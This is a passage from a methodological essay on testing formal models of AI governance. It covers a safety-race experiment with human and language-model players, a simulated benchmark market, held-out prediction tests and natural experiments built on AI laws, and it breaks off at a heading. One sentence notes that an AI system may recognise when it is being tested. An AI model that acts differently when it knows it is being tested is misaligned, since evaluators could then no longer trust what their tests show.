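A constant error of this kind would not change how cases rank, but it can put an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the threshold is about 0.46, so the rule calls for the higher payment at the true ratio of 0.93 but not at the estimate of 0.24. Across 12 simulated cases, the rule gave the right answer in 10 with the true ratio and in 8 with the estimated one. In both extra failures, the regulator would have paid people too little. Multiplying every estimate by 3.8 would fix the problem in this simulation but might not in the real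 world, because the size of the error depends on how accurate the memories already are.

A simulation can also make a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues report a mistake in their first draft. They had conjectured that if a seller removed everything in a memory that revealed something about the person, the share of its value lost would equal the share of the buyer's use that depends on personal traits. The conjecture seemed exact in every setting in the draft, but only because all of those settings produced nearly perfect memories. When they simulated poorer ones, the two shares differed by as much as 0.38.

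They also separate tests that can fail from checks that are guaranteed to pass. One theorem states that a memory can never be more useful than the full history it came from. It held in all 11,200 checks, but the simulation's design made this certain, so the checks showed only that the program worked correctly. Another prediction, about whether wider use of memories reduces the supply of good ones, could have failed its test. It got the direction right about 86 percent of the time. An earlier version had reported 98.9 percent because it discarded half the data points in each simulated case.

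A researcher can also use the technique on Whitfill and Wu's rule that research compute is always one third of training compute. In two hypothetical worlds, training compute stays fixed and researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Researchers and experiments are substitutes in one world and perfect complements in the other.

| | Substitutes | Perfect complements |
|---|---|---|
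| Planted σ | 1.5 | 0 |
| True change in the number of experiments | +1.6% | +0.1% |
| Change in the number of staff | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Change in experiments under the one-third rule | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated σ | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The method gives the same estimate for both worlds, matching the one Whitfill and Wu obtained from the real data. The exercise cannot show which world is closer to the real one, because the planted values are invented. To find out, a researcher would need a record of how many experiments a company ran as its researchers became more expensive.

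## Testing the assumed behaviour in experiments and simulations

A formal model of AI governance contains facts about companies and an assumption about how they choose. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, assume that each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. Outsiders cannot watch a company make such a choice, but an experimenter can put people in the situation the model describes. The experimenter sets the costs, the prize and the risk, so knows every structural parameter exactly. If the players understand the rules but do not act as the model predicts, the assumption about behaviour is wrong for those players.

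Experiments lose realism because players decide alone, in minutes and for small sums, while a company's leaders consult advisers, answer to investors and have years of work at stake. An experiment can show whether the incentives in a model are enough to make people act as the model predicts, but not how much a particular company would spend on safety.

### A race in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a theoretical model because data on the AI race were hard to get. Two players race over many rounds. In each round, a player chooses either safe development, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The players share a small market benefit every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A player who is unsafe in every round has a probability p of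 a setback that wipes out its earnings. A player who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

Each player follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Unlike Armstrong's teams, these players do not work out their best choice. They imitate. A player who earns f copies another who earns g with probability

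1/(1 + exp(−β(g − f))),

where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. Occasionally a player switches strategy at random. The model predicts how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

If the prize is close and far outweighs the benefits along the way, the outcome depends only on s and p. Let P be the prize divided by the number of rounds that a safe player needs. Unsafe players finish s times as fast, so they earn the prize at s times the rate. The average payoffs per round are then:

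- two safe players: P/2 each
- an unsafe player against a safe one: (1 − p)sP for the unsafe player and nothing for the safe one
- two unsafe players: (1 − p)sP/2 each

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety if a safe player earns more than an unsafe one in a population split evenly between the two. This condition is stricter, since it requires P/2 to exceed (1 − p)(sP + sP/2), which means p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

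At s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the players are better off playing unsafe, and imitation leads them to do so. Above 78 percent, they are better off playing safe, and imitation leads them to do that. Between the two boundaries, they would all be better off safe, but imitation leads them to play unsafe because unsafe players win against safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that rules against unsafe development help only in this middle band, and that below it they would reduce welfare. Welfare means the players' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. With more than two teams, the upper boundary rises and the band widens.

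### The same race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this game into an online experiment. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338 people whom they had matched in pairs. Each participant played the part of a company, under these rules:

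1. In each round both players choose at the same time. Safe development moves a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps.
2. If both are safe, each earns 1 point for the round. If both are unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
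4. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, they split the prize.
5. A winner, or a player who ties, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With these payoffs, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each on average, and two who always play unsafe earn 68 each before any setback. When an unsafe player meets a safe one, the unsafe player earns 121.6 and the safe player 5.4. Putting these figures into the imitation condition moves the upper boundary from 78 to 66 percent, so the theory predicts unsafe play at 60 percent risk and safe play at 90.

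The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, filing them before collecting data so that they could not adjust them to the results. The first was that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent. The second was that a person's willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-toss gambles, would predict unsafe play.

The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a true difference of a few percentage points, but it would have detected a switch from mostly unsafe to mostly safe play. Participants' appetite for risk had no significant effect either.

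The prediction clearly failed for people playing the game for the first time, but this is weaker evidence against imitation. Han's model describes where a population ends up after its members have repeatedly seen who earns most and copied them. The participants played one race and never learned how other pairs had done, so they could not copy the most successful players. A test of the imitation assumption would have the same people play many races and show them each other's earnings.

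The researchers added the 10 percent risk group after seeing that the results differed from the original predictions, because a revised model implied clearer differences at low risk. Participants in this group chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent risk. The differences were no longer significant after the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

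### What predicted unsafe play

After rejecting both hypotheses, the researchers looked for other patterns by estimating how the chance of an unsafe choice depended on the previous round and on the players' positions. The table shows their main regression beside the preregistered one, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. The coefficients are changes in log odds.

| Predictor | Main regression | Preregistered regression |
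|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival, if both were last safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 (not significant at 5%) | not included |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a player who had just chosen safe development had a 50 percent chance of switching to unsafe development after the rival chose safe, that chance would be about 65 percent after the rival chose unsafe. Being one step behind would raise the 50 percent chance to about 57 percent.

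The evidence that players respond to the rival's last move is much stronger than the evidence that they respond to falling behind, which gives the paper its title. The coefficient on the rival's last move is at least 0.6 in every version of the main regression, although it halves and narrowly misses significance when each pair has its own baseline. For falling behind, the coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose safe development in the previous round. If the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, it becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. With a single coefficient for all situations, the estimate is 0.065, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

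Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations, not effects, because each move depends on what happened before it. Two players who provoke each other early will both look responsive later. An experiment in which a computer plays the rival and chooses its moves at random would show whether an unsafe move causes an unsafe reply.

### A model revised to fit the results

Many participants began with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival, a pattern that none of the original three strategies includes. The researchers therefore added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. In the resulting model, always-unsafe play dominates at 10 percent risk, the new strategy at 60 percent, and conditionally safe play at 90 percent.

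With strong imitation (β = 2), this model predicts unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three groups, far from the 64, 56 and 56 percent observed. To come closer, the researchers set β to 0.01 and raised the rate of random switching from 2 to 5 percent. Lowering β from 2 to 0.01 reduces the probability that a player copies someone who has earned 50 points more from almost 100 percent to 62 percent.

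This match is weak evidence for the model. If success did not influence imitation, the four strategies would become equally common, and the model would predict 50 percent unsafe play at every risk level, because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped. Adding noise therefore pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, where the data lie. The researchers chose the strategies after seeing participants' behaviour and tuned the noise to the same results, so the model still needs to be tested on new data, for instance at a risk level that nobody has played.

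The model's account of the 90 percent group also depends on the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. A conditionally safe player who meets an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round, copies the rival from then on, and finishes half a step behind. This player is therefore unsafe in almost every round at no risk. A company that lost the AI race would have no such protection if the winner's disaster harmed everyone, as in Armstrong's model.

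### Are the players anything like companies?

The usual objection to such experiments, that students in a game are not AI companies, also applies here, although this was not a student sample. Participants were 28 years old on average, decided alone, could not talk to their rival or sign an agreement, and had no regulator. A participant who beat a safe rival stood to lose about £2.40 if a setback occurred. Someone might ignore the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent chance of losing that amount, yet take great care if their company's survival were at stake.

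The best reply is that the models do not specify who the players are. Han's model is meant to apply to any population whose members face its payoffs and copy those who succeed, whether they are companies or countries. In an experiment the researchers set the payoffs, so the model should predict behaviour better there than anywhere else. If it fails, anyone who still wants to apply it to companies has to say what difference would make it work for them, such as higher stakes or more careful deliberation. That explicit assumption can then be tested by raising the stakes or recruiting experienced managers.

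This reply is stronger when people don't behave as the model assumes than when they do. The weak response to risk is something the modeller needs to explain. The response to rivals shows that people can react this way under competition, but a company's board might not. Neither result justifies a numerical estimate for a real company. The 56 percent rate of unsafe play is specific to this game and its payoffs, so it doesn't belong in a model of OpenAI.

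The reply also does not cover the case in which low stakes caused the failure. An experiment with larger prizes could settle whether they did, but multiplying the prize by 100 would make it £200 a race, or about £34,000 for the 172 pairs, not including payment for anyone's time.

### Language models as players

Language models are far cheaper to recruit than people. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported running seven models through the same two-player race and comparing their choices with the human data. They first asked whether the player understands the game, a question that applies to any such experiment. A language model can return a valid move without knowing who is ahead.

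They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 685 answers to questions about the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model got the rules right but could not follow a race. Its choices also depended on wording. Pham and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and retold the race as different stories. The stories shifted the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points from a plain version when P stood for safe development, but made no difference when Q did.

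They did not run this test on the seven models whose behaviour they reported. Larger models probably track the race better, but the study does not establish this, so the results below describe only the models' behaviour, not their understanding.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Best predictor of later unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | rival's last move |
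| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | position in the race, weakly |
| Humans | 56% | rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | maximum risk |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The researchers also trained a statistical model on each population's choices and measured how much it relied on each of five recorded facts. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people were, but the rival's last move accounted for 7 percent of the predictive weight for GPT-5.4-nano and 48 percent for people. Comparing only averages would have made it look like a good stand-in for people. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at 10 percent risk and in almost none at 90 percent, which is closer to the theory than people's choices were.

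The models' play also varied much less than people's. An algorithm sorted 760 human and AI players into eleven common patterns based on their first five rounds. People appeared in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player that the algorithm could place fell into two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's players fell into three.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two OpenAI models. In Han's model, adding competitors widens the range of conditions under which players end up unsafe against their common interest. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily, but each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

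### Are AI players evidence about companies?

A researcher using these systems to represent a company's board could get 17 percent or 83 percent unsafe play, depending on the system. Changing the prompt's description of the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious version to the boldest had an even larger effect, raising unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured appetite for risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play (−0.015). Without data on real companies, researchers cannot tell which model or description is right, so the results are not evidence about companies.

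Language models still have two uses in these experiments. One is to rehearse an experiment before researchers pay hundreds of people to take part. A rehearsal can reveal an ambiguous instruction or a payoff that makes one option pointless.

Some governance models concern AI systems themselves, for instance agents that negotiate or set prices on a company's behalf. Anyone with black-box access can test these models directly by putting the actual system in the game, with no need for an analogy with people or companies. This has the same limits as any outside test of a closed system, for example that the version may change or the system may recognise that it is being tested. Pham and colleagues warn that "safe" in their game is a label for a move and does not measure how safe an AI model is in general.

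### A simulated market for AI evaluations

Some behaviour involves too many kinds of actor to test in an experiment with pairs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates the whole market around AI benchmarks, with six AI companies, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month.

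Each company's AI has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark gives every ability a weight, which the companies cannot see but learn about from their scores. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Funders and customers respond to the scores, and a company loses customers after serious accidents. Customers' satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. The main measure is the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matches. A positive gap means that the score overstates how well the AI serves those customers.

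The researchers simulated the market in two ways. In one, language models made the decisions of the companies, funders and regulator. In the other, those decisions followed fixed rules. Consumers and media followed fixed rules in both.

They then asked what happens if benchmarks become private. Private scores should be more accurate, because companies cannot train on questions they have not seen. In the simulation, a private benchmark reports its results three months late and divides the credit slightly differently from a public one. When all 13 benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap in the language-model runs shrank on ten of them and widened on three. Those three tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and their gaps widened in all ten runs.

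For example, the clinical benchmark gives 65 percent of its credit to knowledge and 35 percent to reasoning, but the companies in the simulation have invested more in reasoning. If a company's AI has a knowledge level of 0.5 and a reasoning level of 0.7, its public score is 0.57. If the private version splits the credit evenly, the score rises to 0.60, although the AI is the same and its users are no happier. If a benchmark gives most of its credit to an ability in which the companies are strong, an even split lowers the score instead.

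Which benchmark gaps widen also depends on which other benchmarks exist. When the researchers added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based runs, but the gap for instruction following still did.

### Checking a simulation with no real counterpart

Nobody can observe a second AI industry in which all benchmarks are private, so the model's output can't be compared with the real thing, which is the usual check. Dave and colleagues organise their checks using Sargent's (2013) framework from *Verification and validation of simulation models*, which separates four questions.

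| Check | Question | What the researchers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data validity | Are the inputs sound? | tied five of them, such as accident rates and reporting delays, to outside data | they invented how each benchmark divides its credit, and every score depends on it |
| Conceptual validity | Is the design reasonable? | modelled the actors on documented incentives | they did not ask practitioners whether they recognised themselves |
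| Verification | Does the program carry out the design? | kept hidden values out of every actor's reach and logged decisions | little |
| Operational validity | Does the output match the real system? | varied the simulation and compared different versions | no real record exists |

When a system cannot be observed, the fourth question can be addressed only by checking whether the simulation behaves sensibly when something changes and by comparing it with other models. The researchers tried both. Without accidents, the leading company's market share rose in every run, as expected. When private benchmarks divided credit as public ones did and differed only in reporting late, each gap widened in 40 to 70 percent of runs, about what chance would produce, so the late reports were not the cause.

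The main comparison was between running the market with language models and running it with fixed rules. Both gave the same direction of change in the gap for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, and the change for the other benchmark was close to zero. The fixed rules do not use information about whether a benchmark is private, so the result does not depend on how a language model responds to the word "private".

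This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because both versions use the same scoring system. In the rule-based runs, 93 to 96 percent of the change in the gaps came from dividing credit differently for the same abilities, and very little came from companies changing what they invested in. The comparison therefore varied the companies' decisions, which had little effect on the gaps, but kept the scoring system that produced most of the change. The two versions disagreed on the effect of companies paying the organisation that tests them. The market became more concentrated under fixed rules and less concentrated with language models, but there were only two runs with language models, too few to establish either effect.

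The researchers expect the simulation to get only the direction of each effect right, not its size, and they describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. One reason is that the outcome depends heavily on chance. Across 50 runs, the same company's final market share ranged from 7 to 81 percent, largely depending on when it had its first serious accident, so the simulation cannot forecast who will lead the AI industry.

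A simulation can produce a conditional claim that others can check. Here the claim is that making a benchmark private widens the gap when the private version gives more credit to abilities in which companies are already strong. An organisation that runs a real benchmark with public and private questions could test this without access to an AI company. It could work out how each set divides its credit among abilities, score the same AI systems on both sets, and compare the scores with users' ratings.

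## Testing a model on events it was not fitted to

A modeller who knows how a market behaved can keep adjusting a model until it reproduces that behaviour. If the modeller tries 20 independent versions, each with a 5 percent chance of fitting the past by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 64 percent, and readers usually see only that one. A held-out prediction tests the model on a case that played no part in building or fitting it. If that case is equally hard, a version that fitted the past by luck has only a 5 percent chance of passing.

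Economists call this repeated adjustment "data mining". Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe a formal analysis in which a policymaker hires two modellers and rewards each for how well their model fits. Modellers who have all the data can adapt their models to it and overstate the fit. Holding data back prevents this but leaves them less to learn from. In a numerical example, the policymaker did best by holding back half the data. Without data mining, there would be no rigorous reason to hold any back.

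### A school subsidy in Mexico

The standard example of such a test uses a model of Mexican families. In 1997 Mexico began Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in ninth. To measure the effect, the government chose 320 of 506 villages at random to receive payments first.

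Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of a school subsidy using only families who had never received one. The cost of schooling still varied among these families, because older children could work for pay and the wages they gave up by going to school differed.

For example, a family has 1,000 pesos a month, and its child could earn another 600. With a subsidy of 200 for attending school, the family has 1,600 if the child works and 1,200 if the child goes to school. A family with 1,200 pesos, a possible child wage of 400 and no subsidy faces the same choice, so its behaviour can be used to forecast the first family's. In the full model, which is much more detailed, couples decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child studies, works or stays at home.

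The table compares the predictions with what happened among children aged 12 to 15 in the first year. The ranges reflect three ways of measuring the effect and three groups of families used to predict it.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, actual | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Rise due to the subsidy, predicted | 6.4–10.1 points | 7.7–10.8 points |
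| Rise due to the subsidy, measured | 7.9–11.5 points | 3.1–6.8 points |

The model's predictions of overall attendance were very close to the actual figures, but for boys this was because two errors nearly cancelled. The model predicted that 68.8 percent of boys in the villages without payments would attend in 1998, and 72.5 percent did. It then overestimated how much the subsidy would raise boys' attendance. A forecast that the subsidy would have no effect on boys would have missed by about as much. The model also overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school.

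The evidence on boys is imprecise, since only one of the three measured effects was statistically significant. Overall, the model did well for girls and poorly for boys, and a researcher who checked only attendance would have missed the difference. Predictions about AI rules should likewise cover both the change a rule causes and the resulting level.

Such a model is meant to compare policies that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin calculated that Mexico could drop the payments for grades three to five, raise the later ones by 43 percent, and increase the programme's gain in schooling by about a quarter for the same money. The held-out test makes this estimate more credible but does not test it directly. The method also cannot predict reactions to the programme itself. If some families had felt ashamed to take the money, data from families who were never offered it could not have shown this.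 The same problem arises in predicting how a company will react to the publicity around a new law.

Nobody can assign AI companies to laws at random, so a closer precedent may be a pension offer that Todd and Wolpin also describe. In 1982 one firm unexpectedly offered its workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Economists fitted several models to earlier data and compared the models' forecasts with the actual departures. A model in which workers plan ahead predicted the departures better than a purely statistical one.

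### What a rule on one side of the market should do

Outsiders could use the same method to test the predictions of Laufer and colleagues' model of a general-purpose producer and a specialist. The table applies the model's formulas to the simplest case, in which the companies split revenue evenly and all other quantities equal 1.

| Safety floor | Producer's model | Added by the specialist | Finished product |
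|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.45, on the specialist only | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.60, on the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.40, on the producer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Both floors on the specialist lead the producer to cut back, although one makes the product less safe and the other makes it safer. In this example, the producer cuts back under any floor between 0.375 and 0.93. An outsider can therefore look for the cut without knowing whether the floor is above or below the unregulated safety level, which depends on secret costs. In Tsoy's model, the producer has no new reason to cut back if firms already exceed the floor, so checking for a cut could also help to choose between the two models.

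An outsider could put the same safety questions to the producer's AI model and to the specialist's product, before and after a rule on specialists takes effect. Laufer and colleagues' formal model predicts that the producer's model will do worse after the rule and that the gap between the two will widen. If the rule covers only medical products, legal products built on the same producer's model are a good comparison group for the gap, because an unregulated specialist in the formal model adds the same amount of safety whatever the producer does, but a poor one for the finished product's safety, because the producer's cut in safety would affect them too.

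The researcher would have to make the comparison before the companies renegotiate their revenue split. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, the specialist faces a floor of 0.49 and the companies renegotiate to give the producer 88 percent of the revenue. Each then contributes 0.245 instead of 0.25, a change too small for any outside test to detect. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI products.

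### How a company should react to a rival's progress

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, *e*. Suppose complete safety would take ten months of work, *e* is 1 and a company leads by four months. The company spends all four months on precautions, or two months if a rival's new release cuts its lead to two. If the rival pulls two months ahead, the rival spends those two months on precautions, and the company can match the rival only by taking no precautions.

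Outsiders do not know *e*, but in the model, halving the lead halves the leader's precautions whatever *e* is, as long as the leader was not already taking every precaution. Outsiders could therefore check this ratio with a proxy proportional to safety work.

The public records include release dates, benchmark scores (which give a rough measure of the lead), the safety documents that companies publish with new systems, and outside evaluators' statements about how long they had access. The model predicts that after a rival catches up, the leader will release its next system sooner and give testers fewer days with it. Fewer days do not necessarily mean less care, because a company may have automated its tests or started them earlier.

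Timing is a harder problem. Companies may release systems in the same month because they all received new chips, or because one heard of another's plans. A researcher would therefore have to separate surprising releases from expected ones, for example by using forecasts that people published beforehand. The test would have four steps:

1. Choose the companies, the benchmark that defines the lead and the proxy for precautions.
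2. For each rival release, record how far it changed the lead compared with the earlier forecasts.
3. Record the testing time for the leader's next release.
4. Compare the releases that followed a surprise with those that did not.

If five companies each release four major systems a year, the researcher gets 20 observations a year, and most of those releases will not come after a surprise. No published version of this test seems to exist.

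### Models just below a compute threshold

A rule that starts at a fixed amount of training compute gives a developer slightly above that threshold a reason to use less. If many developers do so, there will be more models just below the threshold and fewer just above it than there would be without the rule. Economists call this bunching and look for it around tax thresholds.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counts around 20 models that appeared to be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in early 2025. It warns that developers can avoid the extra duties that apply above the threshold by using techniques that make a model more capable while using less training compute. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be evidence that developers are doing this.

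The test depends on how accurately outsiders can estimate training compute. Suppose that without the rule 20 models would fall in each tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About six would use between 0.5 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and another six between 1 and 2 × 10^25. Suppose also that the developers of the second six all cut their training runs to 0.9 × 10^25. The table gives the average number of models that an outsider would count on each side of 10^25 FLOP.

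| Accuracy of the estimates, nine times out of ten | 0.5 to 1 × 10^25 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 12 | 0 |
| Within 30 percent | 10 | 3 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 7 | 6 |

Chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 0 about once in 4,000 cases, and 10 to 3 about once in 20. A split of 7 to 6 is no evidence of avoidance, even though every developer who could avoid the rule did so. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 3 in the estimates it calls "confident", and many estimates for closed systems are worse. Random errors blur the pile, and a shared mistake about how efficiently companies use their chips would move it away from the line.

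A cluster of models just below a compute threshold is evidence that developers responded to the rule only if it is larger than it would have been without the rule. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists training compute estimates of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Claude 2, 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B, 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5. All four came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI began in August 2025, so their training compute cannot be a response to those duties. A researcher would need to compare the distribution of models before and after the rule, and to repeat the test at thresholds with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25.

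Epoch AI's projection of how many models will cross each threshold could also serve as a baseline, because it does not account for the effect of regulation. But when Epoch AI tested the method on past years, its forecasts two years ahead were off by an average of five models. An error that large would hide avoidance by a few companies. In 2023, Epoch AI also had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models, and a developer who wants to avoid a rule may stop publishing the details needed to estimate compute.

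Bunching is most likely among smaller developers and cheaper models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a leading company that stayed below a fixed threshold would soon fall far behind. Nobody appears to have published a bunching test for an AI compute threshold. The best available design would use only models whose developers publish their training compute, and would report how many developers stopped publishing it after the rule took effect.

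### New laws as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes the rules for some companies and not for others, without any researcher arranging it. The usual method compares the change among companies the rule covers with the change among the rest. If covered companies go from six published safety tests per model to nine, and the others go from three to five, the estimated effect is one extra test per model. This assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

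Recent AI laws fit this method poorly, partly because they came within months of each other. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect on August 2, 2025, California's governor signed the frontier-AI law SB 53 on September 29, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December. Members of Congress also introduced a federal bill on evaluating advanced AI the same day the governor signed SB 53. A company that published more about safety that autumn could have been responding to any of these.

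The three laws also apply to many of the same companies, which sell the same systems everywhere. The developers left for comparison are mostly smaller, and they may change their safety practices as they grow for reasons unrelated to the laws. Comparing the effects of California's 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident and New York's 72-hour deadline is also difficult, because a company subject to both has to meet the shorter one.

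Some of the outcomes are also secret, because both states collect companies' risk summaries confidentially. Counts of reported incidents would be hard to interpret even if they were public, because a reporting law can increase the number of reports without any increase in incidents.

The small number of companies also limits the evidence. Suppose a law covers three of six developers, and all three improve more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this would happen 5 percent of the time even if the law had no effect. If the law covered five of ten developers, the equivalent result would happen 0.4 percent of the time. Both calculations assume that the law was equally likely to cover any of the companies, but these laws cover the largest ones.

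The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI may offer a better test. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. But the postponement is hard to study because companies could follow the amendment through the legislature and stop preparing before it passed. Todd and Wolpin similarly worried that families in the comparison villages expected to join Progresa later. They checked whether their model fitted those families worse after payments started elsewhere, and it did not.

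The two new dates allow a more useful comparison. The duties will apply first to systems for uses such as hiring, and eight months later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If the duties work like a safety floor on specialists, Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that during those eight months makers of hiring tools will add more safety to the underlying models, while makers of AI for medical devices will add the same amount as before. In Tsoy's model, makers of AI for medical devices would also add more safety if their suppliers cut back.

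This design has weaknesses. Companies in the second group may start preparing early, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. Medical devices already have their own safety rules. The AI Act's duties also include record-keeping and human oversight, which a test of the system's answers would not measure.

### Filing the prediction first

Researchers who want to preregister the EU comparison would have to do so before December 2027. The preregistration should name the products, the safety questions, the dates of testing, the comparison group and the result that would count as a failure. Without it, a researcher whose first measure shows nothing can try another, which is data mining again. A model revised after the test needs to be tested on a new event.

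A modeller who does not know the hidden quantities can still make a useful prediction by giving a range. In the safety-spending model, the experts' range for the chance of an accident implied that doubling a company's loss would raise its spending by between 0.30 and 0.90. If spending rises by 0.20, either the model or the experts' range is wrong. If spending were equally likely to change by any amount between −1 and +1, the prediction would succeed by luck 30 percent of the time.

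A prediction only that spending will rise would succeed half the time under the same assumption, and more often if spending usually rises anyway. If safety budgets grow in nine years out of ten, a forecast of growth after a new law will be right 90 percent of the time even if the law has no effect. The prediction should therefore be that the budgets of companies covered by the law will grow faster than those of a comparison group.

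Several correct predictions of direction are better evidence than one. Someone tossing a coin would get five out of five right 3 percent of the time, and at least four right 19 percent of the time. But these figures assume that the predictions are independent. Five predictions about the same three companies in the same year may all succeed or fail for a single reason, such as a fall in investment, and then they are little better evidence than one.

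## Evidence from outsiders who are let in

Proxies, experiments and new laws do not reveal some things, such as how fast a company's unreleased models are improving and why. Sometimes a company shows a few outsiders its internal records under conditions it sets. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic did this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do research.

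### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff time came to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with key employees, on a wide range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

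- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past improvements in the efficiency of training algorithms and in the use of chips
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- training compute in many areas
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team

Outside researchers have had to find proxies for most of these. Whitfill and Wu, for example, could not even separate researchers from office staff.

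METR still depended on Anthropic's records and its employees' accounts. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it did not check their scores by running the tests itself.

### How much faster the models are improving

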